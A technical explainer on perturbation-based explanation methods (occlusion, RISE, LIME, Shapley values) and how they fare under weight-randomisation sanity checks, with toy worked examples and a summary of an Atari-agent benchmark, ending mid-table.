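# Do explanation methods that use only a model's outputs pass sanity checks, and when do they fail?

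## How output-only explanation methods work

An output-only explanation method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by changing parts of the input, running the model on each changed version and recording how the output changes. It gives each part of the input a score, and a high score means that the part strongly affected the prediction. Because the method uses only the model's outputs, it works the same way on a neural network, a decision forest or a commercial service whose owner discloses nothing about it. Researchers also call these methods perturbation-based, black-box or model-agnostic.

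People want such explanations mostly for practical reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, lists four: deciding whether to trust a prediction, choosing between models, improving an untrustworthy classifier, and finding out why a classifier shouldn't be trusted. An explanation can't serve any of these purposes if its scores don't reflect what the model's output depends on.

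### Classifiers, logits and probabilities

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might classify a photograph as "bee" or "fly", or a loan application as "repaid" or "defaulted". The input consists of features. In a table, a feature is one column, such as a patient's age. In an image, a feature may be a single pixel, but explanation methods usually group pixels into patches and count each patch as one feature.

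For each class the classifier computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁ to zₙ of the n classes into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. With two classes only the difference z between the two logits counts, and the formula shrinks to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same step of 2 in the logit adds 38 percentage points in one place and 10 in another. Much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from this flattening. (The probability is also only the model's stated confidence. Its agreement with how often the model is right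 goes by the name of calibration.)

A toy classifier small enough to check by hand will serve as the example. It has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either on (1) or off (0), and its logit for the class of interest is

z = −1 + 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0x₃

When all three features are on, the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.982. The formula shows that x₁ counts most, x₂ somewhat less and x₃ not at all, but an output-only method can't read the formula and has to work this out by querying the model.

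### Alter, query, aggregate

All these methods follow the same three steps. They alter the input by removing some features and keeping the rest, query the model on the altered input, and, after enough queries, combine the recorded outputs into one score per feature. Each score is called an attribution, and the attributions for an image form a saliency map, usually drawn as a heat map over the picture. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) writes the first step as a function π(x, S), which takes the input x and the set S of features to keep and returns an input in which everything outside S has changed. Below, f(S) is the model's output on that altered input.

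Output-only methods make finite changes to the input and measure how the output changes, so they need only the model's outputs. Gradient methods, the main alternative, compute the slope of the output with respect to each input value, which requires the model's weights and intermediate calculations.

Most models cannot run on an input with a missing feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another, called the baseline value. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, list the replacements in use: zeros, a default such as grey pixels, a blurred copy of the image, the output of a generative model that fills in the missing region, or values drawn from the data. They point out that blurring is an incomplete removal. The blurred image still depends on the pixels it is supposed to hide, and a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains visible.

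The choice of replacement value changes the result even in the toy example. Suppose each feature is on in half of the data. Replacing x₁ with 0 lowers the probability by 0.25, and replacing it with its mean, 0.5, lowers it by 0.06. Drawing x₁ at random from the data and averaging the outputs lowers it by 0.13. This differs from the result for the mean because the output is not linear in x₁. Replacing x₁ with 1 has no effect because x₁ is already 1. Similarly, placing a black patch over a black background does not change the image.

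Filling gaps with fixed or independently drawn values also creates inputs that never occur in practice. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) compared two logistic regression classifiers on four features, the first two of which were exact copies of each other. One classifier had coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other had 0, 5, 3 and 1, so they agreed on every realistic input. Their explanations were nearly identical when gaps were filled with values consistent with the remaining features. With a fixed baseline value, or values drawn without regard to the remaining features, the explanations could differ widely, because the queries then included inputs where one copy was present and the other was not. The better method depends on whether the reader wants to know about the model's formula or its behaviour on real data. In practice, fixed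 values are the most common choice for images, because consistent values take a lot of computation and are hard to estimate well.

For the rest of the example, removal means setting a feature to 0.

### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, is the simplest of the methods. It removes one feature, leaves all the others in place and takes the fall in the output as the attribution:

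φᵢ = f(all features) − f(all features except i)

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes the method for images, in which a square patch of one colour slides across the picture and each position takes one query. With d features, the method needs d + 1 queries. In the toy example, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.731 without x₁ and to 0.881 without x₂, and stays the same without x₃. The attributions are therefore about 0.25, 0.10 and 0. The method gives 3, 2 and 0, the coefficients of the formula, when it is applied to the logit instead of the probability.

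Occlusion removes one feature at a time, so it tends to understate the importance of features that can substitute for one another. Here its scores add up to 0.35, although switching off all the features lowers the probability by 0.71. If x₁ is removed while x₂ is on, the model's prediction is still fairly confident.

RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, designed for images, removes many regions at once and at random. Huber and colleagues give the procedure. The method draws a small grid of cells, sets each cell to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image. This is a mask. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the regions where the mask is near 0. The model then scores the masked image, and the method repeats all this for N masks M₁ to M_N. The attribution of a pixel is

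φ(pixel) = (1 / pN) × the sum over all masks of (output on the masked image) × (value of the mask at the pixel)

A pixel's score is roughly the average output over the queries in which that pixel was visible. The toy example has only eight possible masks, so it uses each one once instead of sampling. This gives x₁ a score of 0.93, x₂ a score of 0.86 and x₃ a score of 0.72.

The model ignores x₃, yet RISE gives it a score of 0.72, which is the average output over all eight queries. The score is far from zero because RISE never subtracts the output for queries in which the feature was missing. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only relative to one another, and a score of 0.72 does not by itself indicate a substantial contribution.

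### LIME

LIME approximates a model's behaviour near a single input. It samples neighbouring inputs, fits a sparse linear model to the original model's predictions for them, and treats features with large coefficients as important, according to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 study of LIME's uncertainty. For images, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and then creates the neighbouring inputs by blacking out different combinations of superpixels. Every pixel within a superpixel gets the same score, so the map of scores depends on the segmentation as well as on the model.

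Without the sparsity requirement, the fit is a weighted least-squares problem. LIME looks for the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to β_d that minimise

the sum over sets S of w(S) × (β₀ + the sum of βᵢ for i in S − f(S))²

and reports the coefficients as attributions. The weight w(S) says how much the fit should care about each altered input, and it usually favours those close to the original. With equal weights on all eight queries, the toy example gives 0.43, 0.28 and 0. If the weight halves with every feature removed, the attributions become 0.37, 0.22 and 0. The more the weights concentrate on inputs with few removals, the closer the result comes to occlusion's 0.25, 0.10 and 0. The size of the neighbourhood is a setting that the user chooses, and the model offers no correct value for it. When the number of features forces LIME to sample, the scores can also vary from one run to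 the next.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For an explanation, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Imagine starting with every feature removed and restoring them one at a time in random order. Each feature changes the output by some amount at the moment of its return, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Written over sets, with s for the number of features in S, this is

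φᵢ = the sum over sets S without i of [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × (f(S with i) − f(S))

In the toy example, x₁ is added back before x₂ in half of the orders, and it raises the probability from 0.269 to 0.881, a gain of 0.61. In the other half, x₂ is already present, and x₁ raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.982, a gain of 0.25. x₁'s value is the average of these gains, 0.43. The same calculation gives 0.28 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. The three values add up to 0.71, the difference between the output with no features and the output with all of them.

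Shapley values add up in this way, and they have two other properties. Two features that make the same difference to every set receive the same score, and no feature's score falls outside the range of differences it makes to the various sets. Lin and colleagues cite the standard result that, among methods that combine the outputs linearly, only the Shapley value has all three properties. This is a good argument for using it to divide up a total. It is a weaker argument when the user wants to know what would happen if one particular feature were missing, a question that occlusion answers directly.

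The drawback is that the formula requires a query for every set of features, and d features have 2ᵈ sets. Lin and colleagues could run all 2,048 queries for a wine-quality data set with 11 features. For images of handwritten digits, they treated each patch of 4 by 4 pixels as a feature. The resulting 49 features have more than 500 trillion sets, so they estimated the values from 10,000 random sets.

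Kernel SHAP is the widely used sampled version. It relies on the fact that Shapley values also solve a weighted least-squares problem of the LIME type, provided the weights are right. A set of s features, neither empty nor complete, needs the weight

w(S) = (d − 1) / [(number of sets of size s) × s × (d − s)]

and the fitted line must reproduce the outputs for the empty and the complete set exactly. Kernel SHAP draws a manageable number of sets, queries the model on them and solves the regression. As Covert and colleagues note, it fills gaps by default with values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features. With only three features no sampling is necessary: the six partial sets all carry the same weight, and the regression returns 0.43, 0.28 and 0 again.

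### One matrix applied to the outputs

These procedures look quite unlike each other, but Lin and colleagues show that they share a simple form. Collect the outputs for all 2ᵈ sets of features in one long list v. Then the attributions are

φ = A v

where A is a table of fixed numbers with one row for each feature and one column for each set. The numbers in A depend on the explanation method and its settings, and the model enters only through v. The result covers occlusion, Shapley values and RISE in its exact form. It also covers LIME as long as the weights are fixed and the fit skips the step that discards minor features. Sampled versions approximate the same product from part of the list.

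In the toy example, v has eight entries. The table below lists them with the row of A that produces the score of x₁.

| Features kept | Logit | Probability | Occlusion | RISE | LIME, equal weights | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/3 |
| x₁ | 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/6 |
| x₃ | −1 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/6 |
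| x₁, x₂ | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0.731 | −1 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/3 |
| all | 4 | 0.982 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A method's attribution for x₁ is the sum of the probabilities, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the method's column. Two models that return the same output for every possible input therefore receive the same attributions, however different they are inside. Lin and colleagues observe that some methods outside this family can give such models different attributions. An error in one of the probabilities changes the attribution by the error times the number it is multiplied by. If the model's probability for the set {x₂, x₃} were too high by 0.10, occlusion would understate x₁'s attribution by 0.10 and the Shapley value would understate it by about 0.03.

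### Why the answers differ

The methods have now given several answers about one model and one input.

| Method | Attributions on the probability (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Attributions on the logit (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.25, 0.10, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |
| RISE | 0.93, 0.86, 0.72 | 3, 2.5, 1.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.43, 0.28, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |
| LIME, weight halves per removal | 0.37, 0.22, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |
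| Shapley values | 0.43, 0.28, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |

Covert and colleagues offer a way to sort out such disagreements. They classify 26 existing methods by three independent choices: how the method removes features, which quantity it explains, and how it summarises the results. Some of these methods need more than queries to a trained model. The table keeps the removal method fixed and varies the other two choices.

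On the logit, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values agree exactly. The logit is a plain sum, so a feature contributes the same amount whatever else is present, and a method's choice of queries and weights doesn't matter. RISE differs only because it leaves out the subtraction. On the probability, x₁ contributes 0.61 when x₂ is off but 0.25 when x₂ is on, where the curve has flattened. Occlusion uses only the second figure. Shapley values and equally weighted LIME take the plain average of the two, and LIME that favors nearby inputs gives a value between that average and 0.25. Shapley values and equally weighted LIME match here only because just two features affect the output. They generally differ once three or more features interact.

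Each method correctly computes a different quantity, so two maps can disagree without either being wrong. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless its producer states the baseline value, the output being explained and the summary used.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

We can check the toy classifier's attributions against its formula. A real network has millions of weights and no formula that a person could read, which raises the question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Huber and colleagues call this fidelity.

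A plausible-looking map is no evidence of faithfulness. A procedure that only traced the outlines in a photograph of a dog would produce a map centred on the dog whatever the classifier had learned, and most viewers would find it convincing. Conversely, if a classifier recognises dogs by their leashes, a faithful map would highlight the leash, but it would look wrong to a viewer. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing the maps look, and they object for the same reason to the common habit of adjusting a method's settings by hand until the maps seem reasonable. Two randomisation tests check whether the explanation depends on what the model learned, without relying on viewers' expectations. The weight randomisation test compares explanations before and after replacing the learned weights with random numbers. The label randomisation test compares explanations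 of a model trained on true labels with those of a model trained on shuffled ones. If the maps stay much the same in either comparison, they contain little information about what the model learned.

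## How to run the weight randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the weight randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They illustrate the idea with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. A map that stays the same under random weights can't help anyone debug the model, because a fault in the trained weights would not change the map.

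The test requires access to the model's weights, even when the explanation method does not. Only the owner of a closed commercial service can therefore run it on that service. Outsiders can test the same method with the same settings on a similar open model, but strictly speaking the result applies only to that model.

### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues randomised their networks in three ways. Full randomisation replaces all the weights at once. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works towards the input, randomising one more layer at each step. Independent randomisation randomises a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists a cascade that runs from the input towards the output.

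Full randomisation gives the sharpest contrast because nothing learned remains. Cascading randomisation shows how far down the layers must be randomised before the explanation changes, and randomising one layer independently isolates that layer's influence. The output layer deserves particular attention because it has the greatest influence on the decision, as Huber and colleagues point out.

Adebayo and colleagues drew the random values from a truncated normal distribution, and got the same results with a uniform distribution. One of their networks was Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and they randomised it in 17 blocks. They replaced the biases and normalisation variables as well as the weights, because training sets those too.

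### Measuring similarity

The tester now computes an explanation of the same image for both the trained and the randomised network, then measures how similar the two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues used four similarity measures.

Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. For n features without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of dᵢ²) / (n(n² − 1))

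where dᵢ is the difference between the ranks of feature i in the two maps. The same order gives 1, the reverse order gives −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. One version ranks the signed scores, so a feature that counts against the class comes below a feature that has no effect. The other ranks absolute values and treats strong evidence for and against the class alike, as a heat map in a single colour does.

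The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows at the same position in the two maps and averages the results. For windows A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The small constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the range of values that the maps can take. The remaining measure compares edges. It divides each map into cells, records how strongly the values in each cell change in each direction (a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG), and correlates the two maps' histograms. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet photographs, because both suit natural images better than small pictures of digits or clothes.

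SSIM also depends on how the tester scales the maps. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between −1 and 1. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) divide by the root mean square of all scores instead of the largest absolute score, because the largest score depends on the most extreme pixel and varies a lot between maps. Neither division changes the rank correlations.

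### Gradients, GradCAM and edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test mainly on methods that use gradients. Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomised, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps did not change, however much of the network was random. This method computes a gradient but sets its negative values to zero each time the gradient passes backwards through a rectifier, an on–off unit in the network. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, also failed. In one example, the Guided Backpropagation map of a child's hand X-ray looked almost the same for a network trained to estimate bone age and for one with completely random weights.

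For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the similarity measure. With several blocks of Inception v3 randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird in their maps, and SSIM, the edge histograms and the rank correlation on absolute values all showed a resemblance to the original maps. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, because the signs had changed. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply the input by some form of gradient, and the product of an image and a random gradient still has the image's outline.

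An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness, is a useful comparison because it uses no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, most of all those of Guided Backpropagation and its variants. They explained the resemblance using a very small network with one 3-by-3-pixel filter, a rectifier and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter outputs around it are positive. This pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so the map outlines the objects in the picture even if the filter is random.

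Newer methods can fail in the same way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) replaced the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, another image classifier, with Gaussian noise. SplitLRP, which traces relevance scores backwards through the network, still produced maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and an edge-histogram correlation of about 0.99 with the originals.

### What random weights change for an output-only method

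The output-only methods described earlier compute attributions as φ = A v, where v is the list of model outputs and A contains the method's own numbers. Randomising the weights changes neither the input nor A, so it can affect the explanation only through v.

The attributions change only when the outputs do, and an output change of Δv changes them by A Δv. With three features, A turns eight outputs into three scores, so v can move in at least five independent directions without affecting the scores. A random change, however, almost never cancels out exactly. An output-only method is therefore sensitive to the weights, unlike Guided Backpropagation, as long as the weights affect the outputs. But the test compares maps after scaling or ranking, which discards information, and in several situations the maps can look alike for reasons unrelated to learning.

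### Outputs that barely change

Partial randomisation may leave much of the model's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals around some of its layers. They plotted the logits of all 1,000 classes before and after randomisation and found a strong correlation. If the model still behaves similarly, its explanations should stay similar too.

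A cascade from the top also leaves the lower layers trained until the end. If those layers don't respond to some part of the image, the layers above can't either, so occlusion and Shapley values give that part a score of 0 both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with random weights and two groups of inputs, and bound the probability that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one when the stronger group's contribution is positive. For groups of equal size whose activations differ by a factor of ten, their formula gives about 3%.

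Someone testing an output-only method can run the trained and randomised networks on the same altered inputs and correlate their outputs. Similar explanation maps are a warning sign only if the outputs differ.

### Shifts, scales and signs

Suppose the randomised model returns a × f + b wherever the trained model returns f, where a is positive. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley scores are multiplied by a, while b cancels out because these methods use differences between outputs. RISE scores become a times the old score plus b. In all four cases the features keep their order, and any scaling that subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range produces identical maps. A fully randomised network is unlikely to match a trained one this closely over thousands of queries, but a near match is quite possible with a handful of features.

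If a is negative, the outcome depends on the choice of similarity measure. Reversing every sign in the toy classifier's formula turns each probability p into 1 − p, and occlusion then gives −0.25, −0.10 and 0 instead of 0.25, 0.10 and 0. The rank correlation between the two explanations is −1 on signed values and 1 on absolute values. To catch maps that differ only in sign, Huber and colleagues also compare the original with an inverted copy of the new map and keep the higher similarity. This makes the test stricter, because opposite explanations then count as the same.

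### Shared segments and backgrounds

LIME computes its superpixels from the image alone, so its maps for a trained and a random network have borders in the same places. A measure based on edges detects these shared borders even if the two maps' scores are unrelated.

Backgrounds have a similar effect. Occlusion with a black patch gives a black area a score of 0 before and after randomisation. On absolute values, these patches tie for the lowest rank in both maps and all the others rank above them. If a share b of many patches is background and the scores of the rest are unrelated, the expected rank correlation is

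3b / (3b + (1 − b)²)

When half of the patches are in the background, this comes to 0.86, even though the two maps agree only on where the object is. The cause is the same as for gradient times input. In a linear model, setting feature xᵢ to 0 lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, which is the input times the gradient.

The tester can measure how much similarity the layout alone produces by shuffling the scores among the superpixels, or among the patches outside the background, and comparing the shuffled map with the original. A method has a problem if its maps for the trained and random networks are clearly more alike than the original and shuffled maps are.

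### RISE on a near-constant model

Random networks often give almost the same output for every input. For a small digit classifier, Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. With weights that small, the signal shrinks at every layer, and all ten classes get a probability close to 10% whatever the picture shows.

Occlusion then returns scores near 0. The formula in *RISE* behaves differently. If the output is the same number c for every masked image, the attribution becomes

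φ(pixel) = (c / p) × the average of the masks at the pixel

With infinitely many masks, the average is p everywhere and the map is flat. With a limited number, some pixels are visible more often than others by chance, and the map shows these differences. Stretching the scores to fill the colour range makes the differences look meaningful.

Chance differences in how often the masks show each feature become a problem for the test if both networks get the same masks. In the toy example with p = 0.5, four random masks could keep {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. For a model that always returns 0.5, the scores of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are then 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, because x₁ is visible three times, x₂ twice and x₃ once. For the trained classifier, the scores are 1.37, 0.86 and 0.44. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the first model ignores its input. Drawing new masks for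 each network removes this link, because the chance differences in the two maps are then independent.

### The test on three features

The trained toy classifier has the logit −1 + 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0x₃. Suppose that one draw of random weights gives

z = 0.2 − 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃

With all features on, this logit is −1.3 and the probability is 0.21. The probability rises to 0.31 without x₁, falls to 0.09 without x₂ and rises to 0.67 without x₃. The table compares the occlusion scores and their ranks, where 1 is the highest.

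| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, score | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Random model, score | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| Trained model, rank (signed and absolute) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Random model, signed rank | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Random model, absolute rank | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The signed ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / 24 = 0.5. The absolute ranks differ by 2, 0 and 2, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / 24 = −1. The same two explanations therefore look moderately similar or completely reversed, depending on whether they are ranked by signed or absolute values.

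Both numbers are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. Three features have only six possible orders, whose correlations with a fixed order are 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, so an order picked at random scores 0.5 or higher half of the time. With 49 features and unrelated scores, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and a value of 0.5 would be strong evidence of a real resemblance. For smooth maps, the spread of chance correlations falls between these two cases, because neighbouring pixels have similar scores and the map contains fewer independent values than pixels.

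The baseline also depends on how the similarity measure is calculated. Comparing the original map with both the new map and its inverted copy, and keeping the higher similarity, raises the average chance correlation for three features from 0 to 0.67. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero. But the edge histograms of two uniform noise maps had an average correlation of 0.078. Huber and colleagues adjusted the window and cell sizes of their measures until pairs of random maps scored below 0.04.

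An otherwise harmless difference between implementations can reverse the result. The occlusion implementation that Huber and colleagues follow scores a patch as 1 minus the output without it, instead of the fall in the output. This shifts the whole map by a constant, which makes no difference after normalisation. Without normalisation, all scores are positive, so the absolute ranks equal the signed ranks and the correlation of −1 in the example becomes 0.5.

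A tester who chooses a similarity measure after seeing the results can get almost any verdict, because there are so many. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) sets its rule beforehand. It takes its SSIM cut-off from published research on how people perceive image similarity, and it counts a method as sensitive for an image only if randomising each layer changes the map. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suggest a version of the test that measures how much more complex the explanation becomes instead of using a similarity measure.

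### Checklist

1. Choose the measure, the scaling and the cut-off before computing any maps. For occlusion, LIME and Shapley values, the signed rank correlation is a sensible main measure because the sign has a meaning. RISE scores computed from probabilities are never negative, so the two rank correlations coincide.

2. Use several random seeds. All the images tested on one random network share its peculiarities, and more images don't make up for that. In the three-feature example, the average over 20 seeds still has a standard error of 0.16. Starting with full randomisation keeps the cost down: 50 images, 5 seeds and 1,000 masks per map take 250,000 queries, while a cascade through 17 blocks takes 4.25 million.

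3. Explain the same class for both networks, normally the one that the trained network predicts. The random toy model gives that class only 21%. Explaining its own preferred class instead would reverse all the signs and turn the signed correlation of 0.5 into −0.5.

4. Draw fresh masks or samples for every map, but keep the segmentation, the patch size and the baseline value the same. Also explain the trained network twice with different masks. If those two maps already disagree, a low similarity to the random network's map may be nothing but sampling noise.

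5. Report the size of the scores before any scaling, along with the similarity. An occlusion map with a highest score of 0.0001 looks as vivid after scaling as one with a highest score of 0.25, and only the original numbers show that the random network hardly responded to the image.

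## What the weight test shows for output-only methods

In most published results, output-only methods pass the weight randomisation test. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) argues that they pass automatically, because random weights destroy the model, which then returns wrong confidence scores and so produces a different saliency map. The clearest exception is Noise Sensitivity, an output-only method whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised.

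### The Atari benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from Huber and colleagues, who believe they ran the first weight test of different perturbation-based saliency maps on any kind of model. Their models were agents that play Atari video games. Each agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the last four frames of the game as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images and returns a q-value for each possible action. The q-value estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now. A trained agent picks the action with the highest q-value, much as a classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

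They trained one agent each for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Deep Q-networks play Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly, so the benchmark includes both strong and weak models.

The study compares five methods. Three of them are occlusion, RISE and LIME, and LIME appears in three versions that divide the frame into superpixels with different algorithms. The other two were designed for game-playing agents. Noise Sensitivity blurs a small circle of the frame and computes

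score = ½ × the sum over all actions of (change in the action's q-value)²

SARFA also alters one small circle at a time, but it focuses on the action being explained. It converts the q-values to probabilities with the softmax function and measures the drop in that action's probability, Δp. It then calculates a factor K, which is 1 if the relative preferences among the other actions stay the same and shrinks towards 0 as they shift. The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, 2KΔp / (K + Δp). If the action's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is 0.46 when K is 1 and 0.38 when K is 0.5. SARFA therefore gives a lower score to a change that also shifts the agent's preferences among the other actions.

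Huber and colleagues chose the settings by computer instead of by eye. They tried 4,918 combinations on ten representative game states and kept each method's best combination among those that took no more than about three seconds per map. They ranked the combinations by an insertion test. They did not tune with the weight test because, in their view, that test identifies methods that don't work but doesn't measure how well the others do.

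The weight test used 1,000 states from each game, each first explained with the trained agent. Cascading randomisation then scrambled all five layers in turn, starting from the output layer, and the map at each step was compared with the original using rank correlation, SSIM and edge histograms.

The maps from occlusion, RISE and SARFA depended on the weights about as strongly as those from the best gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because Huber and colleagues publish the similarities as curves, without a table of values, and the two studies used different networks and images. The confidence bands around the curves are so narrow that they are barely visible, but they describe the variation between game states. With only four networks, all of the same type, it is hard to tell how much the result would vary between networks.

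Most Atari games have black backgrounds, which should have made the occlusion maps more alike. The maps' similarity was still low, which makes the result for occlusion more convincing.

### Noise Sensitivity and the output layer

Noise Sensitivity's maps stayed similar when only the output layer was random, which is a serious fault because that layer influences the decision. Occlusion works in almost the same way but did not have this problem. Two differences could explain why. Noise Sensitivity blurs parts of the input, while occlusion blacks them out, and Noise Sensitivity adds up the changes for all actions, while occlusion uses the change for only one.

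Huber and colleagues changed the blur and the score formula one at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but keeping the blur and scoring only the chosen action made the explanations depend much more on the weights. The fault therefore lies in the score formula. Huber and colleagues suggest that summing over all actions measures a general disturbance of the outputs, while scoring one action captures a more specific change.

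An example shows what the sum leaves out. Suppose an agent can move left or right. Blurring a ghost lowers the q-value of "left" by 3 and leaves "right" unchanged. Blurring a wall lowers "right" by 1 and leaves "left" unchanged. If we then swap the output weights of the two actions, the agent goes right wherever it used to go left.

| | Ghost | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Noise Sensitivity, original agent | 4.5 | 0.5 |
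| Noise Sensitivity, swapped agent | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in the q-value of "left", original agent | 3 | 0 |
| Fall in the q-value of "left", swapped agent | 0 | 1 |

The two agents behave in opposite ways, but Noise Sensitivity produces the same map for both. A score for "left" alone reverses the order of the ghost and the wall.

Random output weights have a similar effect on average. Let Δh be the list of changes that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let the output layer have m actions and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance σ². The expected score is then

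½ × m × σ² × (the sum of the squared entries of Δh)

Only Δh in this formula varies between parts of the frame. The map therefore mostly shows how strongly each region affects the layers below, which keep their trained weights. If the trained output layer also responds more to larger changes in those layers, the maps before and after randomisation will look alike. The score for one action is a single weighted sum of the entries of Δh, so new random weights can change both its size and its sign.

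A change in the model's outputs doesn't guarantee that an output-only method will pass the weight test. The explanation also depends on how the method summarises the outputs, and squaring and adding can remove the difference. The same risk exists for a classifier if the score is a distance between two complete lists of class probabilities. Swapping the outputs of two classes is a check that takes little compute and doesn't require access to the weights. An explanation of one class should change after the swap unless the model treats the two classes alike.

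### LIME and the edge histograms

LIME did well on rank correlation and SSIM, but its edge histograms stayed very similar no matter how many layers were randomized. Huber and colleagues think this is probably because all maps of a state share the same superpixel borders, not because LIME depends only weakly on the weights.

This explanation is plausible, and the good results on the other two measures support it, but the evidence is weaker than for Noise Sensitivity, where changing the formula removed the problem. The corresponding experiment for LIME would be to shuffle the scores among the superpixels. According to *Unifying VXAI*, the weight test applies to any type of explanation for which someone can define a suitable similarity measure. An edge histogram isn't suitable for maps whose edges come from the input image, so LIME's result on this measure shouldn't count as a failure.

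### The insertion test

A map can depend on the weights and still rank the pixels badly, so Huber and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring pixels had the greatest effect on the agent. Their insertion test replaces the whole frame with black or random noise, then restores the original pixels 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with those ranked highest by the map. After each step, it records the agent's output for the action being explained. With a good map, the output rises early, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels restored. Maps of random numbers serve as a comparison.

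The test uses two outputs because a q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. One version records the q-value divided by its value for the original frame. The other records the advantage, which is the q-value minus the average q-value of all actions. If two actions have q-values of 51 and 49, the better one has an advantage of 1. A change that lowers both q-values by 20 leaves that advantage the same.

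The table gives the highest mean among the five methods, including all three versions of LIME, and the mean for random maps. The figures after ± are standard deviations over 1,000 states. Some areas are negative because some agents give the fully altered frame a strongly negative value.

| Game | Output | Replacement | Best method | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | q-value | noise | RISE, 1.10 ± 2.0 | 0.85 ± 1.5 |
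| Pac-Man | advantage | noise | RISE, −0.01 ± 1.1 | −0.22 ± 1.0 |
| Pac-Man | q-value | black | Occlusion, 3.08 ± 3.2 | 0.53 ± 0.8 |
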